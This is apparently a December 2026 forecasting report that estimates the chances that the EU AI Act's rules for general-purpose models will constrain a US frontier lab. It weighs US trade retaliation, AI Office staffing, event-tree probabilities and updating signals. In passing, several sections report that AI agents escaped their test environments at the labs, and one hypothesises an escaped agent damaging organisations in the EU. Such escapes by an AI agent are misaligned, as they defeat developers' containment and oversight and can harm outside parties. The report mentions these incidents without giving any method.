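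| 23 December 2025 | The State Department bars five Europeans from the United States | Pressure on platforms to remove content |
| Late June 2026 | Trump threatens a 100% tariff on EU countries that plan new digital services taxes | Taxes |
| 24 July 2026 | Trump announces a trade investigation and predicts a substantial tariff | Fines on Google, Apple, Meta and others |
| 24 September 2026 | The Justice Department asks to support X in court | X's DSA fine |
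| Late November 2026 | The US Trade Representative proposes a 15% tariff on EU goods | Manufacturing practices |

The first US threat came less than two weeks after the Commission fined X. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists SAP, DHL and the French AI developer Mistral among the companies the Trade Representative named. The Commission replied that its rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies", according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*.

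The visa restrictions targeted five people. The best known was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and the other four ran organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation. No serving Commission official was on the list, but anyone who signs a decision against a US lab now knows that Washington has punished individuals.

Trump's threat of tariffs over digital services taxes, reported in Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*, was aimed at national governments. In July he targeted the Commission. Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, report that he announced the investigation the day after the Commission fined Google €890 million, and that he predicted the penalties would be "entirely reversed". Members of Congress had urged him to open such an investigation a few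 days earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*.

The legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against countries whose practices the US government finds unreasonable or discriminatory. It has become more important since the Supreme Court struck down Trump's largest tariffs. *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, cites the anti-dumping specialist Yan Guangpu, who says such tariffs often hit export industries unrelated to the original dispute. A German carmaker could therefore have a strong interest in how the Commission treats OpenAI.

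As of early December, there is no public sign that the US government has formally opened the investigation Trump announced in July. The tariff proposed in November has a different basis (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026), and the EU is one of 14 economies facing proposed tariffs (Euronews, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included*, 2026). Dropping an AI case would not remove the stated reason for that tariff. But the public can comment on the proposal until 5 January 2027, and Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to open its AI cases in December or January, so trade officials in Brussels have a reason to ask for the cases to be delayed by a few weeks.

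None of these threats names the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but US officials have criticised European AI regulation more broadly. Vice-President JD Vance warned at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and two months later the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice. American think tanks have made more specific arguments. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) argues that the Act burdens US companies disproportionately and could weaken them against China. The administration could easily add that argument to a Section 301 case.

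### Would the US government defend the labs?

The US Department of Justice's support for X shows what a defence might look like. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the department objects to how the Commission decided who the "provider" of X was. The Commission fined X's companies and Musk jointly, and its decision refers to the turnover of "the single economic unit ultimately controlled by Elon Musk" or of X Holdings. The department says this approach brings in unrelated American companies and ignores the legal separation between a company and its shareholders.

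That argument would help xAI, which belongs to a larger group that Musk controls, but would do little for OpenAI or Anthropic, since each develops its own models and sells them in the EU. The department's other complaint, about European authority over conduct outside Europe, applies better to them. The agents in this year's incidents escaped from tests on the labs' own systems, and US government lawyers could argue that only American authorities should police those tests.

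The General Court has yet to decide whether to let the United States join the case, for which the United States must show an interest in the result. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the US government tried and failed to join Apple's challenge to a €13 billion Irish tax bill during Trump's first term. Even if the court lets it join this time, the main effect will probably be political. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes the Commission's spokesman as saying that the Commission was ready to defend the decision and that, in trade talks, "nothing will change because of a DSA case".

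The US government has also been harder on its own labs in 2026 than its complaints about Brussels suggest. In June it cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The AI Office has been asking both companies about some of the same subjects.

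Congress is considering penalties too. A Senate bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A year-long violation could cost a company about $91 million, while the EU maximum for OpenAI, based on its 2025 turnover, is roughly $390 million. The bill is not law, and the White House prefers a lighter approach. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) describes an agreement that leaves much of the supervision to the companies.

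If the Commission imposed a large fine, the administration would probably say that safety incidents at US labs are none of Europe's business. It could not easily say that the incidents don't matter while the FTC is investigating them. How strongly it objected would depend on the lab. Cook and Chan note that the Justice Department had intervened for a Musk company twice in three months, whereas Anthropic has spent much of the year in dispute with the government. A binding promise to isolate dangerous tests would provoke a weaker reaction than a fine, because no money would leave the United States and the measure would also protect American companies such as Hugging Face.

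### Enforcement before and after January 2025

If US pressure stopped enforcement, decisions against American companies should have become rarer after Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. The table compares the Commission's known fines on US technology companies in the 22 and a half months before and after that date.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fines | 3 | 6 |
| Total | €3.0 billion | €4.7 billion |
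| Median fine | €798 million | €445 million |
| Of which under competition law | 3 fines, €3.0 billion | 1 fine, €2.95 billion |
| Of which under the DSA and DMA | None | 5 fines, €1.7 billion |

The earlier fines were on Intel (€376 million), Apple (€1.84 billion) and Meta (€798 million). The later ones were the DSA and DMA fines on Apple, Meta, X and Google, and a €2.95 billion fine on Google for its conduct in online advertising.

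The number of fines doubled and the total rose by more than half, so the simple version of the claim is wrong. But the increase is weak evidence of the Commission's courage, because the DSA and DMA were too new to produce fines before 2025. Under competition law, which applied throughout, the number of fines fell from three to one while the total hardly changed. Without American pressure, the later figures might have been higher still.

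The Commission has also kept opening cases. It opened the Grok investigation in January 2026, about a month after the visa restrictions, and in June it ordered Meta to readmit rival AI assistants to WhatsApp.

There is better evidence that pressure delays decisions. According to press reports, the Commission postponed its Google advertising decision in September 2025 after its trade commissioner raised concerns. It announced the fine within days. The X fine came months after the press had predicted it. Google and X also waited longer between preliminary findings and a fine than the Chinese-owned platforms Temu and AliExpress. But Apple and Meta waited only about as long as Temu, and Trump was in office for the last three months of their wait. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to the complexity of the evidence.

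US pressure may also have kept the DMA fines small. But the Commission fined Google almost €3 billion in 2025 despite the trade talks. Its fines on Temu and AliExpress were also small shares of the legal maximum, even though it faced no US pressure over them.

### Pressure inside Europe

European politicians disagree about how strict the EU should be with technology companies. The Digital Omnibus was part of a wider effort to simplify EU law and help European businesses, which has had effects well beyond AI. Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reports that the EU had already narrowed its supply-chain laws under pressure from businesses, and that the United States said the changes didn't go far enough.

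The supply-chain laws suggest that the EU makes its larger concessions by changing legislation. The Commission can present an amendment as its own idea, whereas dropping a case against a named company looks like surrender. An amendment to the model rules is therefore a risk to the forecast, but it would be slow because the Commission would have to propose it and Parliament and the member states would have to agree. The Omnibus also recently left those rules almost intact.

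Talks about how to apply existing law can move faster. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying in April that his government was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever". Three months later, the Commission fined Google under that law anyway. Greer called the Commission's recent actions a threat to stable trade relations, according to the Yicai article.

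Some members of the European Parliament want the AI Office to do more. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), on Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the pace and staffing of enforcement had drawn wider criticism, including from an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Parliament can't order the Commission to open a case, but it can question commissioners in public and withhold political support, and both become more damaging after each new incident.

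The Commission's statements have raised expectations of enforcement. Uuk relays a Politico report in which Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, pledged to keep enforcing the rules and cited the agents that had escaped their test environments. In *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026), Virkkunen argues that the United States is arriving at similar protections through its courts and state laws. Her argument is partly diplomatic, since it is harder to call a rule anti-American if American states are adopting something like it.

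Europe's dependence on American models weighs against enforcement. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needs the strongest models to find weaknesses in European software before attackers do, and for now it gets them with the labs' cooperation. The US government also showed in June that it could cut off all of a model's foreign users at once. A Commission official considering an order against a frontier lab has to think about what Europe would lose if the lab or the US government became less helpful.

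This dependence was much weaker in the platform cases. If X or AliExpress had left Europe, no hospital or power company would have been easier to attack. The dependence is therefore one of the few political factors that the record of past cases doesn't reflect. It matters mainly for orders to restrict or withdraw a model, and hardly at all for a modest fine.

### Staff and expertise

Virkkunen told Parliament this summer that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Agence Europe reported that most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That expertise suits the current inquiries, which concern breaches of computer systems. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. The rest of the office has plenty of other work, such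 as AI policy and research funding, and the Omnibus has just put the office in charge of many AI systems as well.

The DSA team is larger. It had about 130 people in 2025, and the Commission planned to expand it to roughly 200 by the end of that year. Very large platforms and search engines pay for DSA supervision through an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The AI Act has no such fee for model providers, so the AI Office has to compete for money within the EU budget.

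But the DSA team has many more cases. Twelve of its 16 proceedings are still open in full or in part, not counting the unfinished parts of cases that have already led to a fine. Its 200 people amount to about 17 per open case. The AI Office's 40 safety staff would amount to 20 per case if it opened two cases, or 13 if it opened three. The comparison is crude, because both teams also read reports, answer companies' questions and monitor the rest of the market. Still, it suggests that the AI Office can run two cases but would have difficulty with several more, or with two cases and a serious new incident.

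The safety staff also have harder technical work than DSA investigators, who can often find that an advertising archive is missing by opening the website. Showing that a lab's containment was inadequate may require rebuilding the test, with access to the model and people who know how to run it. The labs employ far more such people than the AI Office does and pay them far better.

Outside experts partly make up for the AI Office's limited capacity. The Scientific Panel's 60 members have experience in frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission appointed them in June 2026 for two years, so their terms end in mid-2028, when a case opened this winter might be close to a decision. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety,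 including evaluations of dangerous capabilities and of agents. That could pay for good tests of several models, but it would not cover continuous testing of every release by every lab.

The AI Office can expect little help from national governments for now. According to the Yicai article on enforcement, only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would be their single contact point, even though the deadline was August 2025.

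A small team makes outcomes that require less staff time more likely. Cases about late reports or missing documents need fewer engineers than cases about risk assessment. Settlements also save staff time, because the lab designs much of the remedy and has no decision to challenge in court. A formal evaluation followed by a contested order requires the most staff.

### How much to adjust the estimates

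The estimate that 27% of cases lead to a fine within two years already includes any delay or caution caused by Trump's threats, because it is based on seven fines, all of which the Commission imposed after January 2025. Lowering the estimate further for those threats would count American pressure twice. For example, if the threats had cut the chance of a fine by 20%, a second 20% cut would leave 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the original chance, a total cut of 36%.

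Only new conditions justify changing the earlier estimates. The record contains no DSA or DMA fine on a US company after Trump's announcement of 24 July 2026, so we can't tell from it how the Commission responds to that escalation. For the chance of a fine by the late deadline, a reasonable reduction is 15% for the sharper threats and 10% for the smaller team. The reduction for the smaller team is low because the earlier estimates already allowed for one small office handling both cases. European demand for action after the summer's incidents might raise the chance by 15%. Together these multiply the earlier estimate by 0.85 × 0.9 × 1.15 = 0.88, a reduction of roughly a tenth. The chance of a fine of at least 1% of turnover should fall by about a fifth, since Trump complains most about the size of fines.

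The estimate for orders should also fall by about a fifth. The EU's need for US models and the risk of retaliation justify a 20% cut, and the need for staff to carry out formal evaluations justifies another 15% cut. European pressure justifies the same 15% increase. A grave incident in Europe could quickly overturn this estimate.

US pressure and the AI Office's limited staff make binding commitments slightly more likely, because they take less staff time and give Washington less to object to. The additional commitments would probably be the weaker ones, so the chance of commitments that materially constrain a lab stays the same.

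The other estimates don't need to change. US retaliation has mostly followed fines, so opening a case is less likely to provoke it, and the estimate for proceedings already included political delay. Labs carry out the systemic-risk duties without a decision by the AI Office. The estimate for withholding products already included the bargaining value of blaming the AI Act. An administration collecting complaints about EU rules gives labs slightly more reason to blame the Act, but softer enforcement would give them less reason to withhold a product.

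The ranges below are the author's estimates as of early December 2026, after these adjustments.

| Event | Change | Early deadline (before 1 January 2028) | Late deadline (31 December 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proceedings against a US frontier lab | None | 80–90% | 88–95% |
| Material constraint from the systemic-risk duties alone | None | 3–8% | 6–12% |
| Fine of any size | Down a tenth | 1–4% | 9–18% |
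| Fine of at least 1% of turnover | Down a fifth | 0.1–0.8% | 2–6% |
| Binding commitments | Up a tenth | 3–9% | 17–31% |
| Binding commitments that pass a test | None | 0.5–2% | 3–9% |
| Article 93 order or interim measure | Down a fifth | 1–3% | 3–7% |
| Order or interim measure that passes a test | Down a fifth | 0.2–1.6% | 1–4% |
| Withholding attributed to the general-purpose AI rules | None | 3–8% | 6–16% |

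Trump's term runs until January 2029, so a change of president won't relieve the pressure before either deadline. A formal Section 301 investigation that named the AI Act would justify cutting the estimates for fines by perhaps another fifth. A trade agreement in which the EU promised restraint towards American AI companies could justify halving those estimates.

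## Combining the estimates into a probability

The chance that the EU's general-purpose AI rules materially constrain a US frontier lab is about 13% by the early deadline and 28% by the late one. These totals combine separate estimates for five routes. Two routes, the systemic-risk duties and withholding, account for most of the probability, and neither needs a decision by the Commission.

### The event tree

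A material constraint exists if at least one of the routes below produces an effect that passes the tests. The ranges are the author's estimates from the earlier sections, adjusted for politics and staffing. The calculations use the midpoints, shown in brackets.

| Route | What has to happen | Early deadline | Late deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk duties | A lab delays or changes a frontier model to meet its duties, and this is on the record | 3–8% (5.5%) | 6–12% (9%) |
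| Attributed withholding | A lab keeps a model or major feature out of the EU, and the lab or the Commission names the rules as the reason | 3–8% (5.5%) | 6–16% (11%) |
| Material commitments | The Commission makes a lab's promises binding, and they delay, change or restrict a model | 0.5–2% (1.25%) | 3–9% (6%) |
| Fine of at least 1% | The Commission opens a case, decides it in time and sets a large enough fine | 0.1–0.8% (0.45%) | 2–6% (4%) |
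| Order or interim measure | The Commission orders a change or restriction that lasts long enough | 0.2–1.6% (0.9%) | 1–4% (2.5%) |

The fine route has three steps, and each probability assumes that the previous step has happened.

| Step | Early deadline | Late deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission opens proceedings | 85% | 92% |
| It imposes a fine in time | 3% | 15% |
| The fine reaches 1% of turnover | 16% | 25% |
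| All three | 0.4% | 3.5% |

The products differ slightly from the midpoints in the first table because of rounding. The final result is unlikely even though the first step is almost certain, because the Commission has little time and its fines are usually small.

If the five routes were independent, the chance of at least one would be one minus the product of the chances that each fails to happen. For the late deadline:

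1 − (0.91 × 0.89 × 0.94 × 0.96 × 0.975) = 28.7%

The same calculation for the early deadline gives 13.0%. Adding the five late midpoints gives 32.5%, which is too high because it counts a future in which two routes succeed as two successes.

### Shared causes

The routes are correlated. A Commission that wants to make an example of a lab is more likely to impose both fines and orders, and labs that expect this are more likely to hold products back. Trade policy is another shared cause. The Next Web described AI Act enforcement as another lever for Brussels in a dispute in which Trump had already threatened tariffs over a fine on Google. Settling that dispute could make several routes less likely.

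A lab that gets along with the Commission is more likely to negotiate commitments, which usually remove the need for a fine.

The example below assumes a one-in-three chance that the Commission is confrontational and a two-in-three chance that it is cooperative. These weights reflect the labs' cooperation so far and the political damage a fight with Washington would cause. The probabilities in the example are for the late deadline, and their weighted averages match the midpoints above.

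| Route | Confrontational Commission | Cooperative Commission | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk duties | 13% | 7% | 9% |
| Attributed withholding | 21% | 6% | 11% |
| Material commitments | 4% | 7% | 6% |
| Fine of at least 1% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Order or interim measure | 6.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| At least one route | 44.5% | 19.9% | 28.1% |

Shared causes lower the total from 28.7% to 28.1%. They make several routes more likely to succeed together, and a second success doesn't change a yes-or-no answer. The effect is small because most of the probabilities are small, so the routes seldom overlap with or without shared causes. In a similar example for the early deadline, the total falls from 13.0% to 12.9%.

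The scenarios could differ more than this. If fines and orders never happened under a cooperative Commission, and labs were 16 to 20 times as likely to delay, change or withhold a model under a confrontational one, the same averages would give a total of about 26%. However the routes are linked, the total can't be below 11%, the chance of the most likely route, or above 32.5%, the sum of all five.

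Shared causes matter much more once there is news. A forecaster who became sure that the Commission was confrontational should raise the estimate from 28% to about 44%, even if the Commission had not yet issued a fine or order.

### Results for each definition

Adding up the low ends of the five routes' ranges gives a total of about 7% by the early deadline and 17% by the late one, while the high ends give 19% and 39%. The five estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the ranges below are somewhat narrower.

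| Outcome for at least one US frontier lab | Early deadline | Late deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Any enforcement action, including a request for information | Already happened | Already happened |
| Formal proceedings | 80–90% | 88–95% |
| Any binding decision (fine, order or commitments) | 5–15% | 27–47% |
| Material constraint, looser tests | 13–28% | 30–50% |
| Material constraint, working tests | 8–18% | 20–36% |
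| Material constraint, stricter tests | 0.3–2% | 3–9% |

Two forecasters who agree about everything the Commission will do could therefore still answer 95% and 6% if they interpret the question differently.

The looser and stricter results need new estimates for each route.

| Route, by the late deadline | Looser | Working | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk duties | 14% | 9% | 0 |
| Attributed withholding | 18% | 11% | 0 |
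| Material commitments | 9% | 6% | 3.5% |
| Fine above the threshold | 6% | 4% | 1.2% |
| Order or interim measure | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Total, allowing for shared causes | 41% | 28% | 6% |

The stricter tests remove the first two routes because neither involves a binding decision. An effect would also have to begin by 5 July 2028 to last the required 180 days. The 3.5% for commitments is more than half the working figure because a lab that changes a safeguard usually keeps the change.

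Most past delays by these labs were either much shorter than 30 days or longer than 90, so the 30-day threshold in the looser tests adds relatively few delays that could count as withholding. The threshold has a larger effect on whether a delay can be attributed to the AI Act, because the Act is more likely to be responsible for 30 days of a delay than for 90.

### Which input matters most

In each row of this table, one route moves from the bottom to the top of its range while the others stay at their midpoints. The starting total of 28.7% assumes the routes are independent.

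| Route, by the late deadline | Range | Total at the bottom | Total at the top | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed withholding | 6–16% | 24.7% | 32.7% | 8.0 points |
| Systemic-risk duties | 6–12% | 26.4% | 31.1% | 4.7 points |
| Material commitments | 3–9% | 26.5% | 31.0% | 4.5 points |
| Fine of at least 1% | 2–6% | 27.3% | 30.2% | 2.9 points |
| Order or interim measure | 1–4% | 27.6% | 29.8% | 2.2 points |

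The top two routes both depend on whether anyone says on the record that the rules caused the effect, and this assumption matters more to the total than any single row. If companies and the Commission said so half as often as assumed, the total would fall to about 21%. If the judge could see inside the labs and needed no public statement, it would rise to about 56%. The rules are therefore roughly twice as likely to have a material effect as to have one that an outsider can verify.

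The chance that the Commission opens proceedings has little effect on the total. Raising it from 92% to 100% in the fine calculation adds about 0.3 percentage points. The timing of a case matters more, because a late opening leaves no time for a decision.

### What other forecasters say

There appears to be no public forecast for this question. Polymarket, a betting site, seems to have no market on AI Act fines. The nearest match is an expert survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Two related questions are Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* and Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025).

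| Source | Event | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | The US, UK or EU restricts the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Median of 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034 |
| Manifold | The AI Office or a national authority publicly announces a formal action under the AI Act against a provider of a systemic-risk model in 2026 | May 2026 | 11 traders | 63% |
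| Metaculus | The Commission designates a model as having systemic risk by 31 December 2025 | 18–19 November 2025 | 85, including bots | 35% |

The experts' 25% is close to this report's 28%, but largely by coincidence. Their question covers three governments and only first releases. It leaves out fines, commitments and companies' own decisions, which make up most of the 28%.

The American part of the survey question may be the most likely to come true. The US order against Anthropic's models in June didn't count because the models were already public. Two weeks later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners after the US government asked it to stagger the launch. If the institute counts such a request, the event may already have happened without EU involvement.

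The survey is more useful as a check on the estimate for orders. If the EU accounted for a fifth of the experts' 25%, that would be 5%, the middle of the 3–7% range estimated here for an order of any kind by the late deadline. The one-fifth share is a guess. Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to Article 93 as the first plausible trigger, which suggests a larger share. Those who expected a later one argued that companies' voluntary restraint replaces government action, and the labs' cooperation with ENISA fits that view.

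Manifold's 63% is for a much weaker event, because a formal request for information is enough to satisfy it. The Commission said on 25 November that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which appears to meet that condition. The 63% is therefore comparable to the first row of the results table, not to the chance of a material constraint.

The Metaculus question is about classification, which by itself does not constrain a lab. No designation is publicly known a year after that deadline. On the same site, skmmcj (2025) asked whether the Commission would impose a DMA fine in the last quarter of 2025. It imposed none, but this is weak evidence about how it will enforce the AI Act.

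Another Manifold market, *Will x.com (formerly Twitter) be forced to restrict access to EU users*, resolved as yes in January 2026, although X had not left the EU. Any one of four conditions was enough for a yes, including a DSA fine of at least €50 million. The definition of a material constraint also accepts any one of several events, so a yes to this report's question should always come with a statement of which test was met.

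### Updating on proceedings and preliminary findings

New evidence is easiest to handle with odds. A probability of 28% corresponds to odds of 0.28 ÷ 0.72 = 0.39. To update, a forecaster multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the answer will be yes divided by the chance of seeing it if the answer will be no.

The opening of proceedings by 31 March 2027, which has a probability of about 63%, would raise the probability of a material constraint only slightly. Roughly three-fifths of that probability comes from duties and withholding, which don't need a case. The rest comes from fines, orders and commitments, which an early case usually makes more likely. An early opening therefore has a probability of perhaps 72% in futures with a material constraint, compared with 60% in those without one. The likelihood ratio is 72 ÷ 60 = 1.2, so the odds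 rise from 0.39 to 0.39 × 1.2 = 0.47, and the new probability is 0.47 ÷ 1.47 = 32%.

If March ends without proceedings, the ratio is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.7 and the probability falls to about 21%. The absence of a case would be stronger evidence than the opening of one, because most forecasters already expect a case.

The second signal is preliminary findings by 31 October 2027. Of the 20 DSA and DMA cases with at least nine months of known history, four reached preliminary findings within nine months, so a case that opens early in 2027 has about a 20% chance of reaching them by that date. The chance is perhaps 28% if a material constraint is coming and 16% if not.

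| Signal | Question, by the late deadline | Chance of the signal if yes | Chance if no | Likelihood ratio | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceedings by 31 March 2027 | Material constraint | 72% | 60% | 1.2 | 28% | 32% |
| Proceedings by 31 March 2027 | Fine of any size | 88% | 59% | 1.5 | 13.5% | 19% |
| Preliminary findings by 31 October 2027 | Material constraint | 28% | 16% | 1.75 | 32% | 45% |
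| Preliminary findings by 31 October 2027 | Fine of any size | 55% | 12% | 4.6 | 19% | 52% |

The probabilities in the last two rows are conditional on proceedings having opened, so a forecaster can apply the two signals one after the other without counting the opening twice.

Preliminary findings would raise the chance of a fine far more than the chance of a material constraint, since most fines would be too small to count as one. The findings would also make commitments more likely, because the lab would know what to offer. In its findings of 3 December 2026 on scam advertisements, the European Commission listed measures it expected from Meta, including advertiser verification and better training for human reviewers. Similar findings against an AI lab might list stronger isolation for tests.

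Findings in October would matter little for the early deadline, because a fine would then have to follow within about two months.

The estimate for opening a case already includes Bloomberg's report, relayed by Stanciuc, that cases against OpenAI and Anthropic are close, so raising the total again because of it would count it twice. Later leaks should get more weight the sooner the predicted event is due. On 4 December 2025, The Capitol Forum's *X to Face Fine Under EU Digital Rules as Soon as Friday* (2025) cited two sources with direct knowledge, and the Commission fined X the next day. Reports that spring had predicted a summer penalty, which was months too early.

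### Other signals

| Signal | Direction | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A lab announces a frontier model for the US but not the EU, and names the AI Act | Strongly up | Only the 90 days remain |
| A release note credits Article 55 for a delay or a new safeguard | Strongly up | It supplies the public evidence that is usually missing |
| The Commission announces a formal evaluation of a US model | Up | Mitigation orders need one, and the lab has more reason to settle |
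| The Scientific Panel issues a qualified alert about a US model | Up | The AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to act |
| An escaped agent damages organisations in the EU | Up | It strengthens the legal case and the political demand for action |
| The Commission fines a non-US developer under the model rules | Up for fines | It shows how the Commission sets the amount |
| The Commission says the labs' replies have satisfied it | Down | The most likely cases would disappear |
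| A court reads the research exemption broadly | Down | The summer incidents would probably fall outside the Act |
| The EU promises restraint in a trade agreement | Down | Fines and orders would both become less likely |
| Washington opens a trade case that names the AI Act | Down for fines, slightly up for withholding | The Commission becomes more cautious, and labs gain by blaming the Act |
| Labs keep launching in the EU on the same day through mid-2027 | Slightly down | The largest single route is not materialising |

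Several of these signals could share a cause. A serious escape might lead to an alert, an evaluation and a leak about proceedings within a month. Multiplying together a separate likelihood ratio for each signal would exaggerate the evidence, because the later events would be partly predictable from the first.

### Likely errors

A fine would probably be far below the legal maximum, which news reports often present as the likely amount. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, 3% of its turnover, would exceed €9 billion. The Commission has fined most companies under the DSA and DMA 1–7% of the legal maximum. At that rate, Alphabet's fine would be €90–630 million.

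Counting requests as constraints would make the forecast pointless, because the answer would have been yes within a month of the powers taking effect. No recipient is known to have changed a model in response to a request.

A less obvious error is to study only the cases that ended in fines. The seven fines under the DSA and DMA took about 22 months on average, and four of them came within two years. Based on those cases alone, a case opened in January 2027 would have a 57% chance of a fine by January 2029, compared with an estimated 27% based on all the cases.

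Forecasters can also easily count one event under two routes. The Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 and in October accepted the company's plan to fix the problem (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). A similar sequence at an AI lab could produce both a fine of more than 1% and a lasting change to a model, but it would still count as one yes. To avoid double counting, the first route excludes delays and changes that follow from an order, binding commitments or an EU-only delay. Forecasters who build their own tree need a similar rule, such as assigning each event to the first test it passes.
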